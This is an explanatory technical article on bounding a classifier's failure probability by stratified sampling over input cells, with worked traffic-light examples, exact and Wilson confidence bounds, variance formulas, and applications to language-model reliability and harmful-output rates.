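# Confidence bounds on a classifier's failure probability when each part of its input space is sampled separately

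## A classifier's failure probability as a weighted sum over cells

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. One that reads traffic lights, for instance, takes a camera image and returns red, amber or green. Its failure probability, P, is the chance that it gives the wrong label to the next input drawn from real use. Engineers can't test every possible image, so they estimate P from a limited number of tests. For safety work, they also need to know how much higher than the estimate P might be. One method is to divide the possible inputs into regions, test each region separately, and add up the failure rates, weighting each by how often inputs from that region occur in use. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling.

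P depends on the use as well as on the program. A traffic-light reader that fails mostly in fog has a higher P in a foggy port than in a desert town, though not a line of its code differs. Software engineers therefore tie the failure probability to an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the program meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call P the probability of misclassification per input and define it as an integral over all inputs x:

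P = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x, and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also interpret P as a frequency, the value that the proportion of mislabelled inputs approaches as more inputs are drawn independently from the profile. P is the classifier's version of the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure for systems that act only when called upon, such as the protection software of a nuclear reactor.

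To count failures, testers need an oracle, which is their term for the source of each test input's correct label. The oracle can be a person, a stored record or another program.

### Splitting P into cells

Now divide the input space into m cells, regions that do not overlap and that together cover everything (a survey statistician would say strata). Each cell i has a weight w_i, the probability that an input in use falls in it, and a failure rate p_i, the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from that cell. Every input lies in exactly one cell, so every failure happens in exactly one cell, and the probabilities of those separate events add up:

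P = Pr(failure in cell 1) + … + Pr(failure in cell m)

For a failure in cell i, the input must first land there, which has probability w_i, and the classifier must then get it wrong, which has probability p_i. Hence

P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_m p_m

This is the law of total probability, and it holds exactly for cells of any size, including those that mix easy and hard inputs. Here p_i is the failure probability for inputs in cell i as they occur in use. If most of the fog on a road is thin and the testers photograph only thick fog, they measure a different rate. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, which is easier to defend when the cell is tiny.

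Take a made-up traffic-light reader with three cells and weights that we know exactly. Its testers drew 1,000 images from each cell.

| Cell | Weight w_i | Tests n_i | Failures x_i | Estimated rate x_i/n_i | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (daylight) | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (night) | 0.09 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| 3 (fog) | 0.01 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.00040 |
| All | 1.00 | 3,000 | 45 | | 0.00085 |

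The estimate of P is 0.00085, or about one failure in 1,200 images. Dividing the 45 failures by the 3,000 tests without weighting the cells would give 0.015, nearly eighteen times as much. Fog makes up 1% of use but accounts for almost half of the estimated failures.

### Why testers divide the input space

If the testers had drawn all 3,000 images from the operational profile without using cells, only about 30 would have shown fog, too few to estimate the failure probability in fog with much precision. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, gives a similar example in which all failures come from one region with a weight of 0.01, where one input in ten fails. If the tester allocates 1,000 tests in proportion to use, 10 go to that region, and there is a 35% chance that all 10 pass and the tester sees no failures.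 If the tester instead runs 100 of the 1,000 tests there, about 10 should fail, and weighting the region's failure rate by 0.01 corrects for the oversampling.

That works only if the tester suspects the right region. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined the common belief that dividing the inputs must help. In partition testing, software engineers sorted inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tried one or a few from each. Duran and Ntafos had earlier compared this with plain random testing in simulations and found almost no difference in the chance of hitting at least one failure: 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates, and within that model random testing was always at least 80% as effective. Partition testing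 did clearly better only in other models, where random inputs seldom reached the classes with high failure rates. They attributed the whole advantage to extra sampling where failures can occur.

They measured the chance of finding at least one failure, not the accuracy of an estimate of P, so their result is not direct evidence against the weighted sum. They also distinguish tests meant to find failures from tests meant to build confidence. Unusual inputs are good for finding faults, but confidence in daily performance has to come from tests that resemble daily use. A tester who knows the weights can do some of both, for example by testing heavily in fog and then giving those results a weight of 1%.

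A second reason to divide the input space is that the test results can be reused when usage changes. Suppose a city by the sea buys the traffic-light reader, and its weights are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The failure rate in each cell stays the same, so the new estimate is 0.10 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.040 = 0.0045, which is more than five times the old one and requires no new tests. Strigini and Littlewood recommend the same calculation for software that runs in several modes, provided that the reliability within each mode does not change between the two environments. This condition can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if sea fog is thicker than inland fog, the failure rate of cell 3 has changed as well as its weight.

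Ehrenberger's *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile* carries over bounds in this way instead of estimates. The example is a piece of code with four execution paths and 30,000 past runs, none of which failed. The number of runs on each path determines its upper bound, from 0.00025 for the most-tested path to 0.001 for the least-tested. When 80% of the use moves to the least-tested path, Ehrenberger's bound for the whole program rises from 0.0001 to 0.00069. The bound should rise, but the new figure is too low because the formula multiplies each path's bound by the square of its weight instead of the weight itself. In the correct weighted sum, the least-tested path alone can contribute 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008.

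Dividing the input space also lets an assessor combine different kinds of evidence. The weights can come from unlabelled records of use, which are easy to collect, while the cells' failure rates need an oracle. The rates can also come from different methods. Zhao and colleagues describe their cell estimator as replaceable. The assessor can use random sampling, a sampling scheme built for rare events, or a formal proof that the classifier makes no mistake in part of a cell. When they use a proof, they cautiously assume that the classifier fails on the rest of the cell.

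### From software modes to small cells

The method for neural classifiers combines two older practices, testing by usage profile and testing by partition. In testing by usage profile, a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. Zhao and colleagues call this profile the operational profile, a term they take from a 1993 article by J. D. Musa. According to *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020), Miller and colleagues were asking by 1992 what to do when tests had followed the wrong profile, and proposed dropping some tests, running more, or changing the weights in the estimate.

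Pietrantuono and colleagues wrote the failure probability of a web service as a weighted sum over partitions and treated both the failure rates and the weights as uncertain. They gave each rate a Beta distribution, a flexible family for a quantity between 0 and 1, and gave the weights together a Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for several shares that must sum to 1. New observations update both. Zhao and colleagues modelled their method directly on this paper but changed the definition of a cell. In the older work, a cell was a mode of operation, a function or a range of some input variable. For a neural network, they defined it as a region of the input space small enough that every input inside should have the same correct label. One labelled image then supplies the correct label for all the slightly altered images around it, and the tester can generate as many of those as computing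 time allows.

Dong and colleagues, who extended the method to larger problems, set it out in four steps:

1. The assessor divides the input space into cells narrower than the estimated distance between inputs with different correct labels.
2. From a set of data that represents real use, the assessor estimates the weight of each cell.
3. The assessor samples inputs within each cell, runs the classifier on them, and estimates the cell failure rate.
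4. Finally the assessor assembles the cell estimates into a mean for P, and their uncertainties into a variance and an upper bound.

Zhao and colleagues divided a unit square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells for a toy problem with two classes of points. The plain average of the cell failure rates was 0.0030, and the weighted sum was 0.0049. The weighted sum was higher because the mistakes clustered along the border between the classes, where most of the inputs also fell.

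*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted sum to language models in two steps. It first combines the figures for subdomains such as Python and C++ into one for a domain such as coding, then combines the domain figures into one for the whole model. The paper restricts the method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because a model's successes and failures are no longer independent if it retains information from earlier tasks.

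### What an upper bound means

A point estimate such as 0.00085 does not show how far it may be from the true failure probability. Strigini and Littlewood describe software that can fail but has an even chance of completing a test campaign without a failure. Half of such campaigns therefore give an estimate of exactly zero.

An upper confidence bound allows for this. It is a number computed from the test data by a fixed rule. If testers repeated the whole campaign many times, the number would fall below the true P in at most a stated share of the repetitions, such as 5%. The rule's coverage is the share of repetitions in which the number is at or above P. Suppose n tests are drawn from the operational profile and the classifier passes them all. If its failure probability were θ, it would do so with probability (1 − θ)^n, so n passes give a confidence of 1 − (1 − θ)^n that P is at most θ.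 About 3,000 passes give 95% confidence that P is at most 0.001.

The 95% describes how often the rule works over many campaigns. It is not the probability that P is at most 0.001, and it takes no account of anything else known about the software. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a small, simple program from a competent team and a large one from a company notorious for poor quality. If both pass the same tests, the rule gives the same confidence in each, though hardly anyone would trust them equally. The confidence level is also a choice. Because a supplier could claim any reliability after a handful of tests by quoting a low enough level, Strigini and Littlewood want the customer and supplier to set it beforehand.

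People usually want a value that P falls below with a stated probability, and a credible bound is such a value. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for P before testing, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. The 95% credible bound is the value below which 95% of the posterior lies. To see how much the prior matters, suppose that components A and B each either fail with probability 0.001 or never fail, and that the prior probability of the first case is 10% for A and 90% for B. After each component passes 3,000 tests, that probability drops to about 0.5% for A but is still 31% for B.

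A credible bound is a real probability statement for anyone who accepts the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on the prior by repeating the calculation over a set of priors and reporting the range of results. Strigini and Littlewood generally prefer the Bayesian approach, but they accept confidence bounds as a way to agree on an acceptance test, and they note that the two bounds are often close when there is plenty of data. Neither kind of bound corrects for a wrong operational profile or an oracle that misses failures.

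In the three-cell example, daylight has 90% of the weight but only a third of the tests. None of its 1,000 tests failed, so it adds nothing to the estimate of 0.00085. But if the classifier failed on one daylight image in 1,000, it would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and the daylight failures would add 0.0009 to P, more than doubling it. If it failed on three in 1,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all, and the failures would add 0.0027. The estimate alone therefore doesn't show how large P could still be after these 3,000 tests.

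## The sampling error of one cell's failure rate

Each cell's failure rate is estimated from a limited number of tests, so a second batch would give a somewhat different estimate. To find how different, we consider a single cell and drop the subscript i. If the cell's true failure rate is p and x of its n tests fail, the estimate of p is p̂ = x/n.

### From one test to n tests

Score each test 1 if the classifier fails and 0 if it passes. Over many tests the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A failure has probability p and lies 1 − p away from it, while a pass has probability 1 − p and lies p away, so

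variance of one test = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the tests are independent, their variances add up, and the number of failures x has variance np(1 − p). Dividing x by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of p̂ = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this binomial variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far p̂ typically falls from p. If the traffic-light reader's true failure rate on fog images is 4%, 1,000 tests give a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000) = 0.0062, and halving that would take 4,000 tests. The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand frames from one foggy drive carry less information than a thousand from separate days, but the formula gives the same standard deviation for both.

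Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate the variance too. Zhao and colleagues subtract p̂ from each score, square the differences, add them up and divide by n(n − 1). With scores of 0 and 1 this becomes very simple. There are np̂ failures, which each contribute (1 − p̂)², and n(1 − p̂) passes, which each contribute p̂². The sum is

np̂(1 − p̂)² + n(1 − p̂)p̂² = np̂(1 − p̂)

and dividing by n(n − 1) leaves

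estimated variance = p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

So the tester needs only x and n. The n − 1 corrects a small bias that arises because scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true p. Over many campaigns, p̂(1 − p̂) averages only (n − 1)/n times p(1 − p). After 1,000 tests the correction hardly matters. The estimated standard deviation is 0.0062 for the fog cell and 0.0022 for the night cell.

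### Relative error

The fog estimate has the larger standard deviation, yet in proportion to its size it is the more precise of the two. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the relative error is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on the number of failures observed and not directly on the number of tests. Forty failures give a relative error of about 15%, and five give about 45%. A relative error of 10% requires an np of about 100, which takes 2,400 tests if p is 0.04, 100,000 if p is 0.001, and 100 million if p is one in a million.

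These figures allow for one standard deviation. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, use the usual 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 standard deviations on either side. A margin of 10% of p then requires about 380 failures instead of 100. They recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of p, and a 50% margin requires only about 15 failures.

McGrath and Burke also explain why a fixed margin works badly for rare events. Six million tests are enough for a margin of 0.0004 on any failure rate. That is needlessly precise for a rate of 0.1, but for a rate of one in a million, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.0004, which is 400 times the true value. A relative margin avoids this, but the tester must guess the failure rate p before testing. McGrath and Burke suggest that past experience can often supply at least its order of magnitude.

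### When no test fails

If no test fails, as in the daylight cell, p̂ is 0 and so is the estimated variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). The normal bound, which adds z standard deviations to the estimate, is then also 0. That would mean the reader never makes a mistake in daylight, but its true failure rate there could easily be 0.001 even after 1,000 passes. At that rate, the binomial standard deviation would also be 0.001. The same problem can occur with many more tests if failures are rare enough. At a failure rate of one in a million, about nine in ten campaigns of 100,000 tests would find no failures.

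Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same thing in tests of language models. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) On a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some normal intervals shrank to a single point, and others extended below 0 or above 1.

The problem comes from substituting p̂ for p in the variance. An estimate of 0 is reasonable after 1,000 passes, but it is a poor guide to how much the estimate could vary. The alternative is to find the values of p that could plausibly have produced the data.

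### The exact bound

Clopper and Pearson published a bound of this kind in 1934. For x failures in n tests, their upper bound U is the solution of

Σ C(n,k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of x or fewer failures if the true rate is U. This probability falls as the rate rises. At any rate above U, then, a result as good as the one observed would have had less than a 5% chance.

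Suppose the true rate is p. The bound falls below p only if x is so small that the probability of x or fewer failures, at rate p, is less than α. Let c be the largest count for which this holds. The bound is too low exactly when x is c or less, which happens with probability less than α. If there is no such count, the bound is never too low. Coverage is therefore at least 95% for every p and every n. The bound is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself, but its coverage is usually above 95% because failures come in whole numbers. Software computes the bound, U, as the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

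With no failures, only the term for k = 0 is left:

(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the daylight cell this gives 0.00299. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln α. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about −ln α/n. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications that have not occurred in any of a group of more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the rule gives an upper bound of 0.100, and the exact bound is 0.095. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper bound at 1.8%. The known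 risk with the old agent in their example is 0.15%, so the absence of reactions does not rule out a risk twelve times as high with the new one.

### Five bounds on the same data

Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the variance at the candidate rate instead of at p̂. Its upper bound is the rate p that lies exactly z of its own standard deviations above the estimate:

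p − p̂ = z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose larger root is the bound. With no failures, the bound is z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n at 95%. The midpoint of Wilson's two-sided interval is the estimate after adding z² imaginary tests, half of them failures, as Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. For a 95% interval, that means adding about two failures and two passes.

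If a Bayesian assessor's prior is a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the posterior after *x* failures in *n* tests is a Beta distribution with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*. The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier passes. Assessors who want the prior to have little influence often choose the uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, or the Jeffreys prior, with *a* = *b* = 1/2. Under the uniform prior, the credible bound equals the exact bound for the same number of failures and one more pass.

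The table applies these methods to the three cells of the traffic-light reader. All the bounds are one-sided, at 95%.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Estimate | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Beta, uniform prior | Beta, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (daylight) | 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
| 5 (night) | 0.0050 | 0.0087 | 0.0102 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 0.0098 |
| 40 (fog) | 0.0400 | 0.0502 | 0.0515 | 0.0518 | 0.0517 | 0.0512 |

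At 40 failures the choice of method hardly matters, because the highest bound is only 3% above the lowest. At five failures the normal bound is noticeably too low. If the true rate were just above 0.0087, about 14% of campaigns would find five or fewer failures and so give a bound below the true rate, compared with the stated 5%.

With no failures, the upper bounds range from 0 to 0.0030, and only the exact bound is guaranteed to achieve its stated confidence level. All 1,000 tests would pass in 6.7% of campaigns if the true failure rate were just above the Wilson bound of 0.0027, and in about 15% if it were just above the Jeffreys bound of 0.0019.

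The two Beta columns both use priors meant to be neutral, but for the daylight cell one bound is more than 1.5 times the other. Winkler and colleagues point out that such sensitivity to the prior is typical when the data contain no failures. In the contrast-agent example, lowering a and b together from 1 towards 0 moves the bound from 0.018 to arbitrarily close to 0. They add that priors with a = b are unrealistic because they imply an even chance that the risk is above 50%.

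Their remedy is to base the prior on real knowledge. Someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, gets a bound of 0.11% after the 167 clean cases, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. But most of the difference comes from experience with the old agent, so a regulator who doubts that the two agents are alike has little reason to accept the 0.11% bound. The same would apply to a prior based on an earlier version of a classifier.

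Winkler and colleagues also argue that a high bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their own average estimate of that rate. The supposedly conservative bound therefore made the disorder look less likely. A high bound on a classifier's failure probability is cautious as long as it is used in a sum of possible failures and not in a calculation like this one.

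### How often the intervals hold

Statisticians have checked the coverage of these methods directly, mostly for two-sided intervals. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval at a true rate of 0.005. Coverage rose slowly with the number of tests to 94.5% at 591 tests, then dropped to 79.2% at 592.

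One extra test can do this because failures are whole numbers. When exactly one test fails, the upper end of the interval is about (1 + 1.96)/n, which drops from just above 0.005 at 591 tests to just below it at 592. About 15% of campaigns have exactly one failure, and their intervals all stop containing the true rate at once. The same happens to campaigns with two failures at 954 tests, where coverage falls from 94.8% to 85.2%. Many textbooks allow the normal interval once the expected number of failures is at least five, but at 1,279 tests the expected number is above six and coverage is still only 87.5%.

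McGrath and Burke extended the comparison to rates as low as one in a million. With 600 tests and a true rate of 0.001, the normal interval contained the true rate only 45% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur because 55% of such sets of 600 tests find no failure, which makes the estimated variance zero and gives the interval no width. With eight million tests and a true rate of one in a million, coverage was 89.2% for the normal interval, 95.2% for Wilson's and 96.9% for the exact one.

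They also found that the methods become similar when many failures are expected. For rates of 0.001 or less, all of them had coverage between 94% and 96% at a sample size with about 17 expected failures. The normal interval's coverage still fell outside that range at some larger sizes. At a rate of 0.001, it needed 74,000 tests, or about 74 expected failures, to stay inside the range, while Wilson's interval needed 26,000.

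More recent studies of AI evaluations also favour Wilson's interval over the normal one, though they are less relevant to rare failures. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of models whose accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, normal intervals at the 95% level contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the uniform-prior Beta interval did well, and they recommend both. But an average over all possible accuracies is weak evidence about a classifier that fails once in 1,000 inputs. Anglin likewise ranked the normal interval among the least accurate, but the highest true score in her simulations was 0.95, an error rate of 5%.

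A safety claim needs only an upper bound, and a good two-sided interval does not always supply a good one, because it can cover 95% overall while missing too often on one side and too seldom on the other. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) therefore tests one-sided bounds separately, with 30 tests per sample. At low failure rates, the normal upper bound tended to miss too often, Wilson's usually covered the true rate more than 95% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound had deep drops in coverage near 0. Liu and Kott's own bound, which corrects for the binomial distribution's skewness, had coverage of at least about 90%. Only the exact bound's coverage stayed at or above 95% throughout. At failure rates below 0.095 it covered the true rate every time, because the lowest bound it can give, when all 30 tests pass, is 0.095.

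Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the stated coverage must strictly hold. According to McGrath and Burke, a margin of 40% around a rate of 0.001 requires 34,000 tests with the exact interval and 25,000 with Wilson's. But the stated coverage should strictly hold for a safety claim, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. In the daylight cell, the exact interval raises the bound only slightly, from 0.0027 to 0.0030.

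### Bounds on a language model's harmful output

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact interval to a language model. The model chooses the tokens of its answer (words or parts of words) one at a time, partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. For a fixed prompt, p is the probability of a harmful answer, and each answer is one pass-or-fail test. The oracle can be a human moderator, a second model or, as in several of the experiments, a search for blacklisted words.

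In the experiments, each setting had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, and an answer could be up to 128 tokens long. Random sampling found no harmful answers in any setting, but the upper ends of the 95% intervals still ranged from 0.038 to 0.284 because 1,000 tokens yield few answers. The intervals are two-sided, so their zero-failure formula uses α/2 in place of α. By that formula, 0.284 corresponds to 11 answers and 0.038 to about 95. Each upper end, taken alone, is an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. A one-sided 95% bound from 95 harmless answers would be 0.031.

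Nazeri and colleagues report two main limits of the method. Its lower bound stays at 0 until a harmful answer turns up, which can take an enormous number of samples for a well-trained model, and both bounds hold only at the chosen confidence level. They also note that the bounds jump as samples accumulate. The exact bound for the daylight cell would also jump, from 0.0030 after 1,000 passes to 0.0047 if the next image failed.

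Searching the tree of possible answers gives a better lower bound than sampling from it. The model assigns a probability to every token, so the probability of any answer is known. The search explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This total can never exceed p, however badly the search goes, so the lower bound needs no confidence level. In one setting, the lower bound was about 6 in 10 million, while the upper bound from sampling was 0.049.

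That result proves that harmful answers are possible, which sampling had failed to show. It does not lower the upper bound, which is what a claim that the model is safe enough depends on. Each result also covers only one prompt, and the paper leaves distributions of prompts to future work. A bound for a model in everyday use would have to combine the rates for many prompts, weighted by how often users send them.

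## Adding the cells: the mean and variance for the whole classifier

Once each cell has an estimated failure rate, the estimate for the whole classifier is their weighted sum:

P̂ = w_1 p̂_1 + … + w_m p̂_m

If each p̂_i equals its cell's true failure rate on average, then P̂ equals P on average, however the testers divide their tests among the cells. That division does affect how far P̂ is likely to be from P in a single campaign, as does how well the testers know the weights.

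### Known weights

Suppose the testers know the weights exactly, as they do for the traffic-light reader. Multiplying an estimate by w_i multiplies its error by w_i, and so its variance by w_i². If the testers sample each cell separately, the errors are independent and their variances add up:

variance of P̂ = Σ w_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i

As before, the testers put p̂_i in place of p_i and n_i − 1 in place of n_i. For the three cells this gives:

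| Cell | Weight | Standard deviation of p̂_i | Contribution to the variance of P̂ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (daylight) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 (night) | 0.09 | 0.0022 | 4.03 × 10⁻⁸ | 91% |
| 3 (fog) | 0.01 | 0.0062 | 0.38 × 10⁻⁸ | 9% |
| All | 1.00 | | 4.42 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |

The standard deviation of P̂, the square root of the total variance, is 0.00021, or about a quarter of the estimate of 0.00085. Fog accounts for almost half of the estimated failures but only 9% of the variance, because the formula squares its small weight.

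The daylight variance is zero because we substituted p̂ = 0 into the formula, and this error matters more here than in a single cell. If the reader failed on one daylight image in 1,000, the daylight cell would contribute 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ to the variance, eighteen times the table's total. The true standard deviation of P̂ would then be 0.00092. The estimated standard deviation of 0.00021 therefore reflects only the uncertainty about night and fog, which together make up a tenth of the reader's use.

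### Comparison with sampling from the profile

The testers could instead have drawn all 3,000 images at random from the operational profile and ignored the cells. The variance would then be P(1 − P)/n. If P is 0.00085, the standard deviation is 0.00053, two and a half times the figure for the three cells. To see where the difference comes from, split the variance of one random test into two parts:

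P(1 − P) = Σ w_i p_i(1 − p_i) + Σ w_i (p_i − P)²

The first sum is the variance within cells, which arises because two fog images can have different outcomes. The second is the variance between cells, which arises because it is random whether the next image shows fog or daylight.

Proportional sampling fixes the number of tests in each cell at n_i = w_i n, so chance no longer decides how many images show fog. The variance of P̂ is then Σ w_i p_i(1 − p_i)/n, which is the within-cell part alone. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, state the result for balls drawn from urns with replacement. Because proportional sampling removes the between-cell part, its variance is lower than that of simple random sampling unless all the cells have the same failure rate, in which case the two variances are equal.

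For rare failures, though, the gain is small. With 2,700 daylight, 270 night and 30 fog images, the standard deviation would be 0.00053 again, and the variance only 2% lower than with simple random sampling. The between-cell share of the total variance cannot exceed the highest cell failure rate, which is 4% here, so almost all of the variance comes from not knowing which inputs within a cell will fail.

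Much larger gains are possible where cells differ more. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) measured an image classifier's accuracy on public benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's images into ten cells by how likely the classifier was to be right, as estimated from its own confidence or that of a stronger model. Sampling by cell then needed about a tenth of the labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and about a fifth on a set of car photographs. On a third benchmark, it did not reduce the number of labels needed. For proportional sampling alone to reduce the number of labels tenfold, at least one cell would need a failure rate of 90% or more. That can happen when a classifier's own confidence identifies its mistakes, but it is unlikely in a system that is nearly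 ready for a safety claim.

The larger gain in the traffic-light example comes from testing night and fog far more often than they occur, and it depends on the daylight failure rate being as low as it appears. If the reader failed on one daylight image in 1,000, P would be 0.00175. Testing 1,000 images in each of the three cells would then give a standard deviation of 0.00092, against 0.00076 for 3,000 images drawn at random from the profile. Klaassen and Lenstra prove that when all cells fail at the same rate, any allocation other than the proportional one is worse than ignoring the cells. In that case, the equal split would make the variance 2.45 times as large, equivalent to drawing only about 1,220 images from the profile.

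Their title refers to another effect, which appears when testers draw from a fixed archive and never use an image twice. Avoiding repeats reduces the variance more in one large sample than in many small ones, so dividing the sample loses some of that reduction. If all cells fail equally, proportional sampling then has at least (N − 1)/(N − m) times the variance of simple random sampling, where N is the number of images in the archive and m is the number of cells. With 100,000 images, this factor increases the variance by 0.002% for three cells and doubles it for 50,000.

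### Estimated weights

In practice the assessor has to estimate the weights as well, usually from unlabelled records of use. Each term of the sum is then a product of two uncertain quantities, a weight W and a rate F. Write w and p for their means and V(W) and V(F) for their variances. If W and F are independent, the mean of their product is wp, and the mean of its square is the product of the two mean squares, (w² + V(W))(p² + V(F)). Subtracting (wp)² leaves three terms:

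V(WF) = w² V(F) + p² V(W) + V(W) V(F)

Zhao and colleagues add this up over all cells to get the variance for the whole classifier. The first term comes from the formula for known weights. The second comes from the error in the weight and is proportional to the square of the failure rate, so misjudging how often fog occurs is harmless if the reader never fails in fog. The last term combines the errors in the weight and the failure rate, and is normally small.

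Suppose the assessor of the traffic-light reader estimated the weights by counting how many of 1,000 unlabelled images fell in each cell, and found 900, 90 and 10. Each weight then has a binomial variance, w_i(1 − w_i)/1,000. The table gives the three terms in units of 10⁻⁹.

| Cell | From the rate | From the weight | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (daylight) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (night) | 40.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
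| 3 (fog) | 3.8 | 15.8 | 0.4 |
| All | 44.2 | 17.9 | 0.8 |

The total variance is 62.9 × 10⁻⁹, so the standard deviation rises from 0.00021 to 0.00025. The main uncertainty for night is still how often the reader fails, while for fog it is how often fog occurs, since ten foggy images in 1,000 give only a rough estimate of fog's weight.

Strictly, the last term should be subtracted rather than added when w and p are estimates. The square of an estimated weight is on average too large by V(W), and the square of an estimated rate by V(F), so the first two terms together are on average too large by 2V(W)V(F). In this example the correction changes the total by less than 3%.

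The unlabelled images must also be separate from the tests, or at least more numerous. If the same n images supply both the weights and the rates, cell i has weight n_i/n and failure rate x_i/n_i. Their product is x_i/n, so the weighted sum is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, and dividing the input space into cells has not made the estimate more precise.

### Weights from a smoothed density

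Counting data points works for three cells. Zhao and colleagues had 62,500 cells, most of which would contain no data points and so get a weight of zero. They therefore estimated the operational profile as a smooth surface and took the weights from it.

The technique is kernel density estimation. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, describes it as turning each data point into a small bump and adding up the bumps. For n data points X_j in d dimensions, the estimated density at x is

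f̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − X_j)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, often a normal curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. (Zhao and colleagues print h instead of hᵈ, but h is correct only in one dimension.) A cell's weight is the density at its centre multiplied by the cell's area, which was 0.004², or 0.000016, in their example.

At any given x, f̂(x) is an average of n independent terms, one for each data point, so it has a variance that shrinks as n grows. The theoretical formula for this variance contains the unknown true density. Zhao and colleagues avoid that by using the bootstrap, a way of imitating repeated data collection:

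1. Draw n points at random from the n data points, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a new density to these points and read off its value at the centre of each cell.
3. Repeat this B times and compute the variance of the B values for each cell.

Multiplying that variance by the square of the cell's area gives V(W), which goes into the product formula.

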